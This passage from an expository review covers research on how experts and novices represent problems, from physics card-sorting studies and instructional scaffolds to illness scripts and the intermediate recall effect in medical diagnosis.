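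The problem never mentions a "before and after situation", which is how the physicists described such cases. Chi and colleagues call this a second-order feature, a property that the reader has to infer from the stated facts. Once the physicist had inferred it, she knew the form of the equation: the energy that the block loses by falling equals the energy stored in the spring. If x is the compression and g is the acceleration due to gravity, the block falls a total distance of h + x, so

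Mg(h + x) = ½kx².

One of the students started from the objects. The falling block made him think of gravity, which gave the force F = Mg. The spring made him think of the spring formula, which gives the force F = kx if one ignores its direction. Both formulas contain F, so he set them equal:

Mg = kx.

Both of the student's formulas are correct, but together they give the compression when the block is sitting still on the spring, rather than the maximum. At maximum compression the spring pushes up harder than gravity pulls down, which is why the block bounces back. If a 2 kg block falls 50 cm onto a spring with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, the student's equation gives a compression of about 2 cm, while the physicist's gives about 16 cm.

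The student's answer also leaves out the height. If it were right, a block dropped from a rooftop would compress the spring no further than one placed on it gently. Someone who had never heard of conservation of energy could catch this mistake if they thought to ask what happens when the height changes.

The same difference appeared across all 20 problems. The students said they had based their approaches on friction, gravity, pulleys and other things named in the text. The physicists mentioned initial conditions, the absence of external forces, or a question about a single instant. "Spring" was the only feature both groups mentioned. When a girl on a motionless merry-go-round throws a rock, a physicist compares the system before and after the throw, sees that no outside force turns it, and chooses conservation of momentum. When a problem asks about the moment a rope breaks, the physicist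 looks at forces.

A separate group of eight novices and eight graduate students circled the words that helped them judge how difficult each problem was. The graduate students circled fewer words, almost all of which the novices had also circled. Judging difficulty is not quite the same as choosing a method, but the result suggests that the novices noticed the important words and lacked the inferences that an expert draws from them. Highlighting those words might reduce distraction, but a novice would still have to infer that a falling block and a compressed spring describe the states before and after an event.

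### Working forward and working backward

*Models of competence in solving physics problems* (Larkin, McDermott and colleagues, 1980) described two computer models, one of more competent solvers and one of less competent ones. The models differed in how they selected principles and in how automatically they applied each one. They accounted well for the order in which people applied principles to problems about motion and forces.

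Novices often work backward from the quantity they need to find, while experts often work forward from the quantities they are given. Suppose a block starts from rest and slides a length L down a smooth ramp at an angle θ, and the problem asks for its speed v at the bottom. A student working backward starts with v and remembers that v² = 2aL. The acceleration a is unknown, so the student looks for another equation, finds a = g sin θ, and then calculates v. Someone working forward starts with the angle and calculates the acceleration, then the speed. Both use the same equations, so their finished solutions may look identical. But the student working backward has to remember the original goal while finding the acceleration, which takes up working memory.

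Chi and colleagues connect working forward to how a physicist represents the problem. A physicist who has decided to use conservation of energy already knows that the equation will set the energy at one point equal to the energy at another, so the choice of equation depends less on the unknown. The physicist still has to read the question, because the unknown can change the best method, as it does in the problems about the man on the rope, which differ only in the unknown. Textbook exercises are also easy for physicists, and working forward may partly be a sign that someone finds a problem easy. If so, physicists would work forward less on problems from their own research.

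### Testing the result on other people

Surface features affect experts too. Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre (1989), in *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, asked people to judge whether two mechanics problems would have similar solutions. Experts relied mainly on deep structure, but they did clearly worse when surface similarities interfered. Novices relied mainly on surface features, although they could use deep structure under some conditions.

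In a second experiment, Hardiman and her co-authors compared novices who had the same level of experience. Those who used principles more sorted problems more like experts and scored higher in problem solving. This is better evidence than a comparison of students with physicists, but it does not show that thinking in principles made the novices better solvers, because able or hard-working students might develop both skills.

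Surface features also affect whether students can reuse what they have learned. In a typical experiment, students learn to solve one problem and then try another with the same deep structure. Chi and VanLehn report in *Seeing Deep Structure From the Interactions of Surface Features* that students generally succeed only when the two problems look very similar, and that they basically copy the earlier procedure.

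The sharp divide between novices and experts reported in 1981 looks weaker in large classes. In *Assessing Expertise in Introductory Physics Using Categorization Task*, Mason and Singh (2011) asked 180 students in a calculus-based introductory course, 223 students in two algebra-based courses, 21 graduate students and 7 professors to categorize 25 problems. Many more of the students labeled their categories by principle than in 1981.

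| Share of people who used each label | 1981 novices (8) | 1981 experts (8) | Calculus-based students (180) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclined planes | 50% | one person at most | 18% |
| Springs | 75% | 25% | 30% |
| Newton's laws | one person at most | 75% | 38% |
| Energy principles | one person at most | 75% | 73% |
| Momentum principles | 25% | 75% | 64% |

(Where the table has "one person at most", Mason and Singh enter a dash and take it to mean that nobody used the label. But the 1981 paper listed only labels that at least two people in a group had used.)

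The two studies used different problems, which could explain some of the gap. Most of the original problems are lost, and Mason and Singh could recover only seven. They gave these seven to one of the algebra-based classes, where 19% of students used inclined planes as a label and 31% used energy principles. The 1981 study also recruited its few undergraduate volunteers through an advertisement, whereas Mason and Singh tested whole classes.

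Students find it easier to use the right label than to use it consistently. Mason and Singh counted a group as good only if it was based on a principle that could be used to solve the problems in it. By this measure, the calculus-based students put 34% of problems into good groups, and the algebra-based students who sorted the same set put 19%. The graduate students did better on average, but their results overlapped a lot with those of the calculus-based students. The professors did far better than both, and the gap between them and the graduate students was larger than the gap between the graduate students and the introductory class. The doctoral students used as experts in 1981 may therefore have been a poor choice.

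In one problem, two equal balls of putty hang side by side on strings. Someone lifts one ball to a height h and lets it go, and it sticks to the other when they collide. The question is how high the pair will swing. Most professors said that the problem needed both conservation of momentum, for the collision, and conservation of energy, for the swings before and after it. Most of the calculus-based students and many of the graduate students named only one. A student who applied conservation of energy to the whole process would get h/2. The correct answer is h/4, because half of the energy turns into heat and deformation in the collision. The solver has to know where a principle stops applying as well as which principles are relevant.

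Interviews showed that a poor label did not always mean a poor representation. One student knew about the more general category of forces but put a problem under "friction" because he thought "force" was too vague. Professors were more comfortable with broad categories, and one said he had taken the task to be about physical laws and procedures. Part of the difference in sorting may therefore reflect what people think the experimenter wants. Many of the physics professors Mason and Singh consulted also thought that any grouping that led to a correct solution should count as expert, even if it was inelegant.

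The professors made mistakes as well. Some put a problem under a principle that would not solve it, but corrected themselves when Mason and Singh asked them to reconsider or outline a solution. Mason and Singh compare this with an earlier study by Reif and Allen, in which many physics professors at Berkeley said that a swinging pendulum has zero acceleration at its lowest point. That is true of a block on a spring at the middle of its motion, but a pendulum follows a curve, so it is still accelerating towards the pivot. The professors had recognised a familiar type of problem and answered from memory. Experts' first impressions of a problem can be wrong, and they can test them by working through the solution.

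### How the choice of problems changes the result

In *An empirical approach to interpreting card-sorting data*, Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer (2012) write that attempts to repeat the 1981 result fail more often than not. They base this on an informal survey of physics education researchers, who said that such failures go unpublished. They also describe a published replication by G. Henry Veldhuis with 94 introductory students and 20 professors. Two sets of ordinary textbook problems gave no clear result. When Veldhuis used sets that crossed objects with principles, the professors sorted by principle, while the students sorted in a more complicated way than by object alone.

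Wolf and his co-authors then had 18 professors and 23 students sort 50 problems. They drew a diagram for each person, with a line between any two problems in the same pile. To compare two people, they counted how many lines they would have to add or remove to turn one diagram into the other. The largest source of variation was whether people were "stackers", who made a few big piles, or "spreaders", who made many small ones, and this had little to do with expertise. The difference between professors and students came second.

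This ranking depends partly on the method. A person who sorts 50 problems into five piles of ten produces 225 lines. Someone who agrees with all five piles but splits each in half produces only 100. The two could have the same view of the physics and still differ by 125 lines. The result therefore shows that personal sorting habits can hide expertise in this kind of test, but not that expertise matters less than those habits.

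Wolf's dissertation, *Expert and Novice Categorization of Introductory Physics Problems* (2012), used the same data to study the problems themselves. He drew 275,000 random subsets of ten problems and measured how well each subset separated professors from students. The separation ranged from almost none to nearly complete. Subsets tended to separate the groups better if they covered a wide range of textbook chapters and required different kinds of procedure. Easy problems also worked better than hard ones. These properties explained about 43% of the variation between subsets. The data for every subset came from the same 41 people, who had sorted all 50 problems at once, so the findings need testing on a new group.

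Wolf says that researchers have to "rig" the cards to get the famous result. Some of this is ordinary experimental design, because if every spring problem in a set depends on conservation of energy, nobody can tell whether a person grouped them by the spring or by the principle. But a set that separates the two also exaggerates how badly students will do elsewhere. In a normal textbook chapter, a student who takes a spring as a clue to use energy will often be right.

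Professors organise introductory problems by principle more reliably than students do, and students who think in principles tend to solve problems better. But many students use principles some of the time, and most people fall between the two extremes. Many descriptions of the 1981 paper go further than this evidence supports. The detailed account of how physicists infer second-order features still rests mainly on two physicists and two students. It is plausible, and the spring problem shows why such inferences would matter, but the large sorting studies did not test it.

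### Sorting written solutions

An overseer usually judges a solution that someone else has written. Harper studied this kind of judgment in *Expert-Novice Comparisons to Illuminate Differences in Perceptions of Problem Solutions* by asking people to sort several written solutions to one mechanics problem into groups. Two samples of college students, one more experienced than the other, focused on surface features and presentation, while physics instructors looked more closely at the deep structure. A student who judges by presentation would have little reason to reject Mg = kx, which combines two well-known formulas and needs only one line of correct algebra.

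## Lending physics students an expert's analysis

In the 1980s, researchers at the University of Massachusetts at Amherst tested whether thinking in principles makes students better at physics. They wrote a computer program that led students through a physicist's analysis step by step, then checked whether the students had improved.

*Hierarchical Problem Solving as a Means of Promoting Expertise* (Mestre, Dufresne and colleagues, 1988) calls the program the Hierarchical Analysis Tool. Students work through a series of menus, first choosing a general principle and then describing the conditions of the problem. Each menu depends on their earlier choices. At the end, the program converts the choices into equations. It has no information about the problem, so it can't give students feedback on their choices.

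### From eight choices to an equation

In the sample problem, a small block of mass M slides along a frictionless track that curves downward and then runs level. The block starts from rest at a height h, and the student has to find its speed on the level part.

| Menu | Options | Right choice here |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | Newton's second law or kinematics; angular momentum; linear momentum; work and energy | Work and energy |
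| Type of system | Conservative; non-conservative | Conservative |
| Energy that changes | Kinetic; potential; both | Both |
| Kind of kinetic energy | Translational; rotational; both | Translational |
| Kinetic energy at the start and end | None at the start; none at the end; some at both | None at the start |
| Kind of potential energy | Gravitational; spring; both | Gravitational |
| Potential energy at the start and end | None at the start; none at the end; some at both | None at the end |
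| Is there another body to examine? | Yes; no | No |

A conservative system loses no mechanical energy to friction or similar forces. Kinetic energy is the energy of motion, which is translational if the object travels and rotational if it spins. Potential energy is stored energy, such as the energy in a raised block or a compressed spring.

After the last choice, the program displays a general rule:

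W = E(final) − E(initial),

where W is the work done by friction and other non-conservative forces. The student's choices set W to zero, the final energy to ½Mv² and the initial energy to Mgh, so

½Mv² = Mgh.

The student still has to do the algebra. The mass cancels, which leaves v = √(2gh), and a block that starts 80 cm up reaches about 4 metres per second.

The menus follow the same order as the physicists' if–then rules, with the principle first, then the conditions, then the equation. They also require the student to describe the block before and after its slide, which the physicists in the 1981 study did without prompting. But a student who starts by choosing Newton's second law will have trouble, because the acceleration changes with the steepness of the track and the problem doesn't give the shape of the curve. The program will still return equations that match the student's choices.

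### What changed after five hours

Mestre and his co-authors recruited 42 undergraduates who had finished a first-semester physics course with a grade of B or better, and used pretest scores to divide them into three groups of 14. Every group solved the same 25 problems, five at a time, over about three weeks. One group used the tool. Another used a database of 178 textbook equations, searchable by problem type (such as "inclined plane"), variable or physics term. The third group worked as they would on homework, with their old textbook at hand.

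Everyone took two tests before and after these sessions. One was a set of 20 similarity judgements. Each item gave a model problem and two others, and students chose which of the two they would solve most like the model. Only one shared the model's principle, and sometimes the other shared its objects. A student who went by surface features alone would score about 50%, missing every item where only the wrong choice shared the model's objects, getting every item where only the right choice did, and guessing on the rest. The other test had seven exam-style problems and took about an hour.

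| Average score, before and after | Similarity judgements | Problem solving |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Analysis Tool | 56% → 66% | 29% → 41% |
| Equation database | 61% → 61% | 36% → 45% |
| Textbook | 62% → 58% | 32% → 44% |

Only the students who had used the tool got better at judging similarity, and the difference in improvement between the groups was statistically significant (p = .02). Their biggest gain, 17 percentage points, came on the items where surface features competed directly with the principle. But their overall gain of ten points amounts to only two more items out of 20, and this group started with the lowest score, so part of the gain could be chance. Their final score of 66% was still only about a third of the way from pure surface matching to a perfect score.

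No group improved significantly more than another at problem solving. Mestre and colleagues attributed the gains to practice in general, which is plausible, but the experiment had no group that took the tests without practising.

The program's record of keystrokes showed that students carried out an appropriate analysis on fewer than half of the 25 problems, which may explain why the tool didn't help more. They often failed to borrow the physicist's analysis even with the menus in front of them, so it isn't surprising that they hadn't acquired it by the final test. Mestre and his co-authors pointed out that the students had no way to tell whether they were using the tool properly, and that five hours is a short time to reorganise one's knowledge of mechanics.

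They also suspected that the first menu accounted for most of the tool's effect. A student who has to name a principle 25 times may learn that the principle matters, even if many of the later choices are wrong. This would explain why the tool affected similarity judgements more than problem solving, since knowing what to look for is a large part of judging similarity.

### A better result in 1992

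The group's fuller report, *Constraining novices to perform expert-like problem analyses* (1992), described three experiments. In the first, novices again made more expert-like similarity judgements after using structured analyses. The second traced this change to novices' greater use of deep structure in the reasons they gave. In the third, the analyses did improve problem solving.

The 1988 result therefore can't support the claim that borrowed analyses change only how students classify problems. But the later paper's conclusion is only that such analyses "can improve" problem solving, not that they usually do, and the paper comes from the same research group. The evidence for the shift in classification is stronger. Gerace, a member of the group, emphasised this shift in his 1992 talk and said that a brief exposure to the tool had been enough to produce it.

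In a related test, students explained how a physical situation would behave if something about it changed. Mestre, Dufresne and colleagues (1993) found that students who had used the tool relied more on concepts in their explanations, while the other groups did not. Explaining a situation in terms of concepts is useful even to a student who can't yet finish the calculation. An overseer reading someone else's solution might need this skill more than the algebra.

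### Adding feedback

Feedback should help if students failed because nobody told them when they were wrong. Docktor, Mestre and Ross (2012), in *Impact of a short intervention on novices' categorization criteria*, tested this on students at the end of an algebra-based mechanics course. The students saw pairs of problems on a computer and judged whether they would solve both in a similar way. Some then learned only whether they were right, while others got a detailed explanation connecting each problem's features to the relevant concepts and principles.

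Students who received the explanations cited principles more often in their reasoning, while those who were only told whether they were right mostly cited quantities in the problem statement. Yet students did poorly on the judgements, and Docktor and colleagues concluded that beginners still find it hard to decide whether a principle is appropriate.

Students can evidently learn to talk about principles before they can choose the right one. The student in 1981 who labelled two momentum problems "Conservation of Energy" had the same difficulty. When a test of understanding asks for reasons, a novice who has read a few expert explanations may give reasons that sound much better than the judgements behind them.

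AI models can now give this sort of feedback while a student is still working. In *Towards Just-in-Time Adaptive Feedback* (Lee, Bralin and colleagues, 2026), students in a Purdue University physics course with an enrollment of more than 1,000 described in words how they planned to solve a quiz question. A language model then pointed out concepts they had missed or misunderstood, without giving the answer. Instructors had written 50 examples of good feedback for the model to imitate.

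In the question, a force F pushes the lower of two stacked blocks, and both blocks move together. The student must find the force that the top block, of mass m, exerts on the bottom block, of mass M. Both blocks accelerate at F/(m + M), so the bottom block must push the top one forward with a force of mF/(m + M). The top block therefore pushes back on the bottom one with an equal force, in the direction opposite to F. More than half of the students in three earlier semesters got this wrong, compared with fewer than 10% of those who had the model's help.

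That is a large improvement, but it only shows how students performed while they had the help, and the comparison is with students in other semesters. Hints were also unusually powerful on this quiz because one wrong option had the wrong direction, another used the wrong block, and the third combined both errors. A reminder to think about direction could therefore rule out two of the three.

The hints also worked even though the model was not very good at diagnosing students. The best version that Lee and colleagues tested predicted a student's type of error, or that there was none, with 61% accuracy. They attribute the hints' success to the instructors' examples, which covered the commonly missing concepts whatever the model predicted. A fixed reminder about direction and mass might have done nearly as well, but they didn't compare the two.

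### Guiding the description

In 1984, Joan Heller and Fred Reif had more success with guidance that began at an earlier stage. In *Prescribing effective human problem solving processes*, they focused on how a student describes a mechanics problem before looking for a solution. They recruited 24 undergraduates with at least a B− in the first term of physics and randomly assigned them to three groups.

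One group of students followed a detailed procedure in which they identified the important moments and objects, described each object's motion, drew the forces acting on it, and checked the description. Another group followed looser directions, much like the problem-solving hints in a textbook. A control group had no guidance. Heller and Reif then scored whether each student had described the motion correctly, described the forces correctly, written valid equations and reached the right answer.

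The students with the detailed procedure did better than the control group on all four measures, and on three of them they also did better than the students with textbook-style hints. The control group did no better than it had on the pretest. Heller and Reif wanted to know whether the procedure works when people follow it, so this is good evidence that students can borrow a description, but weaker evidence that they would keep producing one by themselves.

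One likely reason that this worked, when the menus did not (at least in 1988), is that the procedure broke the work into manageable pieces. To describe the forces on a block, a student can list everything that touches it, since each contact may exert a force, and then add gravity. Choosing a principle from a menu of four instead requires a judgement about the whole problem. The studies also differed in their students, tests and amount of training, so this explanation is not certain.

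An even smaller experiment had a similar result. In 1979, Jill Larkin and Reif taught ten students seven principles of electric circuits until they could use each one. Five of the students then learned to analyse a circuit qualitatively before calculating anything, while the other five got the same amount of extra training without this. Each group made 15 attempts at problems, and the students who had learned qualitative analysis succeeded 13 times and the others 7. With five people per group, the difference was not statistically significant. But these students already knew the principles well, and a scaffold may only be useful to students who do.

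### Worked examples

Students can also study a worked example, which gives the problem, the steps and the answer. For the block on the track, it might explain that energy is conserved because there is no friction, that all the energy is potential at the start because the block is at rest, and that all of it is kinetic on the level section.

Worked examples help because searching for equations takes up working memory. Gerace argued that students can be so intent on the answer that they have little attention left for noticing patterns. Students reading a worked example don't have to search, so they can pay attention to how the wording of the problem leads to the steps.

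Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance*, pooled 55 studies of students from elementary school to university. Worked examples raised performance by 0.48 standard deviations on average, enough to move a student from the middle of a class to about the 68th percentile. The studies were about mathematics, but their textbook problems have a lot in common with those in introductory physics.

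A student can follow a worked example without learning when to use it. The principle is already chosen in the example, and the student may not notice that there was a choice.

### Explaining the steps to oneself

Self-explanation is meant to fix this by having students supply the missing reasons, including the conditions each step depends on. On reading ½Mv² = Mgh, a student might ask why the equation has no term for friction, then find the word "frictionless" in the problem. They might also ask why the left side has no potential energy term, and realise that the author measured height from the level part of the track.

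In *Self-Explanations* (1989), Chi and other co-authors recorded students thinking aloud as they studied worked examples in mechanics. Students who later solved problems well had often explained the examples to themselves. They worked out the conditions for each step, related the steps to principles in the textbook and noticed when they didn't understand something. The weaker students explained less, misjudged how well they understood, and kept returning to the examples while trying to solve problems. This study alone could not show that explaining causes learning, because students who were already better might simply explain more.

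Later experiments prompted some students to explain and left others to study as usual. Bisra, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Inducing Self-Explanation*, combined 69 results and found an average benefit of 0.55 standard deviations. So prompting helps, at least across the range of subjects and tasks they included.

Adding self-explanation prompts to every worked example may not help students. In the mathematics meta-analysis, examples with prompts had smaller effects than examples without them. The studies with and without prompts also differed in other ways, so the finding may not hold when the same teacher tries both. But explaining takes effort, and a novice who doesn't yet know why a step is valid may invent a bad reason.

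### Comparing two cases

Comparing two problems can reveal what neither makes obvious alone. Psychologists have used one pair of stories since the early 1980s. In the first, a general wants to capture a fortress, but the roads are mined and only small groups of soldiers can pass safely. He divides his army and sends the groups down different roads to arrive together. In the second, a doctor wants to destroy a tumour, but rays at full strength would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path. The doctor can aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions.

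To compare the stories, a reader has to match the army with the rays, the fortress with the tumour, and the roads with the paths through the body. Soldiers and rays have nothing else in common, so the reader is left with the idea of dividing a force and bringing it together at the target. The reader can then learn that idea separately from the soldiers, and is more likely to remember it when a problem involves neither armies nor medicine.

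Readers may not make the comparison unless told to. In *Avoiding missed opportunities in managerial life*, Thompson, Gentner and Loewenstein (2000) gave management students two business cases that illustrated the same negotiating strategy. Some students wrote advice for the main character in each case, while others compared the cases and worked out a principle. The students who compared them were nearly three times as likely to use the strategy in a later face-to-face negotiation. No one in the advice group mentioned a parallel between the cases, although both were on the same page.

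*Learning Through Case Comparisons* (Alfieri, Nokes-Malach and Schunn, 2013) covered 57 experiments and found an average benefit of 0.50 standard deviations from comparing cases. The benefit was larger when students had to look for similarities and when they were told the principle after comparing. It was also larger when the test came immediately, so some of the advantage may fade.

Docktor's students also compared pairs of problems, but they did badly. They had to decide whether the two problems shared a principle, whereas students in the negotiation experiment could assume so because the researchers had already chosen a matching pair. When a teacher picks the pair, students don't have to make that judgment, which is the part novices find hardest.

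### When help gets in the way

A scaffold that helps a beginner may slow down someone who knows more, which psychologists call the expertise reversal effect. A student who sees at once that the track problem calls for conservation of energy still has to go through eight menus and gains nothing from them. If a detailed explanation solves the problem differently than the student would, working out how the two approaches fit together also takes up working memory.

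*A cornerstone of adaptivity* (Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier and colleagues, 2025) is a meta-analysis of 60 studies with nearly 6,000 participants. People who knew little about a subject learned about 0.5 standard deviations more with high assistance than with low. People who knew more learned about 0.4 standard deviations less with high assistance, so the extra help hindered them. The "experts" in this research are often students who know somewhat more than their classmates, so a learner could outgrow a scaffold quite early.

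Learners may not notice when this happens. Before designing their hints, Lee and colleagues showed students two versions of AI feedback, one written for novices and one for advanced students. Students who had scored above average on every relevant test were more likely than weak students to choose the advanced version, but most of them still preferred the one for novices. Lee's group suspected that the model was bad at writing advanced feedback. People may also like explanations that are easy to read, whether or not they learn more from them. We can't tell from a survey of preferences which is right.

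### Choosing the principle

The Hierarchical Analysis Tool supplied a list of principles, the order in which to consider them and the equations that followed from them, but the student had to decide which principle applied to the problem. A better list would not remove that step, because a student has to work out whether any energy is lost before applying the condition "no energy is lost".

The word "frictionless" in the track problem is almost enough to identify the type of system. In the putty problem from the sorting studies, the student chooses from the same two menu options, but the text doesn't mention a loss of energy, so the student has to know that the collision causes one.

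Savelsbergh, de Jong and Ferguson-Hessler (2002), in *Situational Knowledge in Physics*, reached a similar view after reviewing attempts to improve students' representations. They thought general advice on how to analyse problems helps little, and that students need to know how particular features matter in a particular field. In some visual tasks, a minute of instruction about what to look for can be enough because the feature is visible, whereas physics students have to infer it.

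Their own experiment raises another problem with building scaffolds by copying experts. They gave people electrodynamics formulas and asked them to describe problems where each would be useful. The six experts differed from the 12 first-year students in some ways, but the six stronger students differed from the six weaker ones in other ways. If that holds in larger groups, what a weak student needs to learn next may not appear on a list of what experts do.

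Someone judging a finished solution only has to decide whether its principle fits. Harper (2001), in *Assessing Problem Solving with "Diana"*, asked students and instructors to evaluate a student's solution to a mechanics problem. The instructors were more likely to make specific criticisms, while the students spoke more in generalities. The 1988 menus could give students specific things to check, such as whether the solution treats the system as conservative and whether it leaves out a body, but the menu experiment didn't test that use. A student could still go through every menu for the putty problem, call the collision conservative, and approve the wrong answer of h/2.

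## Illness scripts and remembered cases in medical diagnosis

A textbook physics problem contains the facts a solver needs and few others. In a patient's history, some details are irrelevant and some may be false, and the doctor has to work out which ones belong together.

Vimla Patel and Guy Groen used the following case in a 1986 study, and other researchers have reused it. An unemployed man of 27 comes to an emergency room after four days of fever and shaking chills. He gets short of breath climbing stairs, and he recently lost the sight in his right eye for about 45 seconds. He says a cat bit him a week ago. His temperature is 41 °C, his pulse is 124 and his blood pressure is 110/40. He has puncture wounds in the crook of his left elbow, bleeding at the back of his left eye and red blood cells in his urine. The doctor hears a murmur near the aortic valve, where blood leaves the heart.

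Schmidt and Boshuizen (1993), in *On the origin of intermediate effects in clinical case recall*, worked out a full explanation of the case with the help of two internists (specialists in adult medicine). The man has probably injected drugs with a dirty needle and invented the cat bite to explain the marks on his arm. Bacteria from the needle have spread through his blood and infected the aortic valve, a disease called acute bacterial endocarditis.

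### Bundling causes into concepts

In a companion paper, *On Acquiring Expertise in Medicine* (1993), Schmidt and Boshuizen proposed that medical knowledge develops in stages. Students first learn how disease disrupts the body and store this as a large network of causes and effects. When they read a case, they reason from each symptom back to a cause. After applying the same chains of causes many times, and especially once they start seeing patients, they group parts of the network under a few clinical concepts, a process Schmidt and Boshuizen call encapsulation. These concepts then become part of illness scripts, which are mental pictures of a disease and the people who get it. Doctors also come to rely on memories of individual patients.

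For the man with the fever, a student and an experienced doctor might represent the findings like this:

| Findings | The student's chain of causes | The doctor's concept |
|---|---|---|
| Fever, chills, sweating, exhaustion | Bacteria enter the blood, the immune system reacts and the body raises its temperature | Sepsis |
| Murmur, low blood pressure between heartbeats, breathlessness | The infected valve no longer closes properly, so blood leaks back into the heart, which has to pump it out again | Leaking aortic valve |
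| Brief blindness, bleeding in the eye, red cells in the urine | Material breaks off the valve, travels along the arteries and blocks small vessels in the eyes and kidneys | Emboli |

The doctor has three concepts to think about, while the student has a dozen or more facts and links. Encapsulation therefore resembles chunking in chess, a comparison Schmidt and Boshuizen also make. In their theory, the doctor can still unpack a concept into its causes when a case is difficult.

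The written explanations of this case show the same contrast. One fourth-year medical student wrote 42 propositions, or small units of meaning, and tried to account for almost every finding. The student suspected that the man injected drugs, but still blamed the cat for the bacteria and added that the man's weak immune system had failed to get rid of them. An internist with 11 years of experience wrote ten propositions, which included endocarditis of the aortic valve but did not mention bacteria or sepsis.

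### The intermediate effect

People who know more about a subject usually remember more of what they read about it. Baseball fans recall more of a report on a game than other people, and chess masters recall more of a board. In medicine, however, researchers repeatedly found that advanced students recalled more of a case than either beginners or experienced doctors, a pattern they call the intermediate effect.

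Schmidt and Boshuizen tested it on 120 people in the Netherlands, in five groups of 24. Three groups were medical students in their second, fourth and sixth years. The other two were first-year health sciences students, who served as laypeople, and internists with at least two years of experience. Everyone read the endocarditis case, a 270-word text containing 71 propositions. Within each group, eight people had three and a half minutes to read it, eight had 75 seconds and eight had 30 seconds. They expected to make a diagnosis and did not know they would have to recall the text.

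With three and a half minutes, all three groups of medical students recalled significantly more than the internists and the laypeople, and the internists recalled slightly less than the laypeople. With 75 seconds, only the fourth- and sixth-year students recalled more than the other groups. With 30 seconds, the students no longer recalled more than the internists, and the internists and sixth-year students recalled more than everyone else. Diagnoses became more accurate with each step in expertise.

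The students recalled much less when they had less reading time, but the internists' recall did not change reliably. With only eight internists at each reading time, the study could have missed a moderate change. Schmidt and Boshuizen concluded that students need time to work through the causes, which fixes the details in their memory. Internists quickly recognise a few familiar concepts and remember those concepts. One internist's recall consisted almost entirely of summaries, such as "septic syndrome". Another common summary, "septic condition", covers 26 of the 71 propositions. Internists wrote five times as many of these summaries as sixth-year students.

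Part of the effect may come from how the test works. A chess player has to put every piece back on the board, while a doctor can just write "septic". Doctors are also used to writing brief case notes. Schmidt and Boshuizen took this objection seriously. They replied that doctors' accounts differ from students' in content as well as length, and that the intermediate effect also appears in tasks that require no recall. This is a fair reply, but we still don't know how many details the internists could have listed if asked.

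To test whether thinking about causes improves recall, Schmidt and Boshuizen had another 100 people say everything they knew about endocarditis, for either 30 seconds or three and a half minutes. Everyone then had 30 seconds to read the case. After the longer warm-up, medical students recalled more of the case and the intermediate effect returned. The internists recalled about the same amount either way, although they had said more about endocarditis than any other group. They had the detailed knowledge and were willing to talk about it, so a lack of motivation does not explain their short answers.

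The longer warm-up did not make anyone's diagnosis more accurate. This comparison is hard to interpret because talking about endocarditis gave everyone a large hint. But it shows that people can remember more of a case without getting better at diagnosing it.

Other studies have mostly found the same effect. In a 1989 experiment by Boshuizen with 48 students and 16 family doctors, fourth- and fifth-year students recalled almost twice as many items as second-year students, and more than the doctors. Two other studies found no significant difference between levels of expertise, which Schmidt and Boshuizen attribute to short reading times. However, one team found the effect with only 45 seconds per case. Those cases were short, so the reading time needed for the effect to appear probably depends on the length and difficulty of the text.

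As with recall, medical students wrote more in their explanations than internists or laypeople did. Judging the explanations by length or detail would therefore have favored the students over the internists, who were better at diagnosis. Choosing the shortest explanation would not work either, because laypeople also wrote little.

The number of key concepts in the explanations did rise steadily with expertise. Schmidt and Boshuizen had a list of 11 such concepts, which were just enough to account for the case. A judge with that list could have told the groups apart fairly well, but two internists had to help write it.

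### Does biology stay separate from clinical knowledge?

Experienced doctors seldom mention biology when they think aloud about a routine case. In *The Role of Biomedical Knowledge in Clinical Reasoning*, Monajemi (2014) contrasts one explanation, encapsulation, with the two-worlds view developed by Patel and her colleagues. In their view, biomedical science consists of principles about how the body works, while clinical knowledge connects signs and symptoms to diseases. They argue that the two have different structures and call for different kinds of reasoning, and that expert doctors diagnose without using the biology.

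If a doctor's concept of sepsis contains the causal chain in compressed form, an explanation of the fever spells out knowledge that contributed to the diagnosis. If the two-worlds view is right, the doctor recognises sepsis from its signs and then builds a biological explanation from separate knowledge, so the explanation could be biologically sound without describing how the doctor reached the diagnosis.

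Boshuizen and Schmidt (1992), in *On the Role of Biomedical Knowledge in Clinical Reasoning*, tested three possible reasons why the doctors did not mention biology. The doctors might have forgotten it, might remember it but no longer use it, or might use it in encapsulated form. Twenty people at different levels of expertise read a case of acute pancreatitis (inflammation of the pancreas) presented on 20 cards. They thought aloud as they read, then explained the biology behind the case.

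The experts had more detailed biomedical knowledge than the students, so they had not forgotten it. Their thoughts while reading also overlapped 56% with their later explanations, compared with 15% for beginners. Boshuizen and Schmidt took this as evidence of encapsulation, because the clinical concepts experts used while reading seemed linked to the biology they gave afterwards. But the overlap may have been higher because experts settled on a diagnosis sooner, and people who keep the same diagnosis in mind tend to repeat themselves.

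Several other findings fit both views. Patel and her colleagues found that doctors gave more biological explanations for cases outside their specialty. Schmidt and Boshuizen say that these doctors fell back on an earlier layer of knowledge, but a supporter of the two-worlds view could say that they switched worlds. The warm-up experiment doesn't settle the question either, because if internists diagnose without biology, reminding them of it should not change what they recall.

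Monajemi argues that the two camps define basic science differently. Supporters of encapsulation mean pathophysiology, the study of what goes wrong in disease, while supporters of the two-worlds view mean the anatomy and physiology of a healthy body. A doctor could use the first every day and the second hardly ever. This distinction removes some of the disagreement, but it does not settle whether a doctor who thinks "sepsis" is using compressed knowledge of causes or has simply learned which signs go together. The review *How expertise develops in medicine* (2007) found that most studies were consistent with encapsulation and illness scripts, but that the role of biomedical knowledge was still debated.

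### What an illness script contains

Paul Feltovich and Howard Barrows proposed the illness script in 1984. It has three parts: the enabling conditions, which make a person more likely to get the disease; the fault, which is what goes wrong in the body; and the consequences, which are the complaints and signs that result. A script for shingles might start with an elderly person in poor health. The fault is the chickenpox virus, which has stayed in the nerves since childhood. The consequences are pain and blisters along one nerve, often in a band around one side of the body.

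Illness scripts resemble the scripts people have for everyday events. In a restaurant, most people expect a menu and a bill without anyone mentioning them, and a doctor who suspects shingles expects blisters in the same way. The script also gives the facts an order. In a 1986 study that Schmidt and Boshuizen describe, people read a case with its sentences in the usual order or scrambled. Scrambling had a large effect on beginners' recall, but experts recalled both versions in the usual order.

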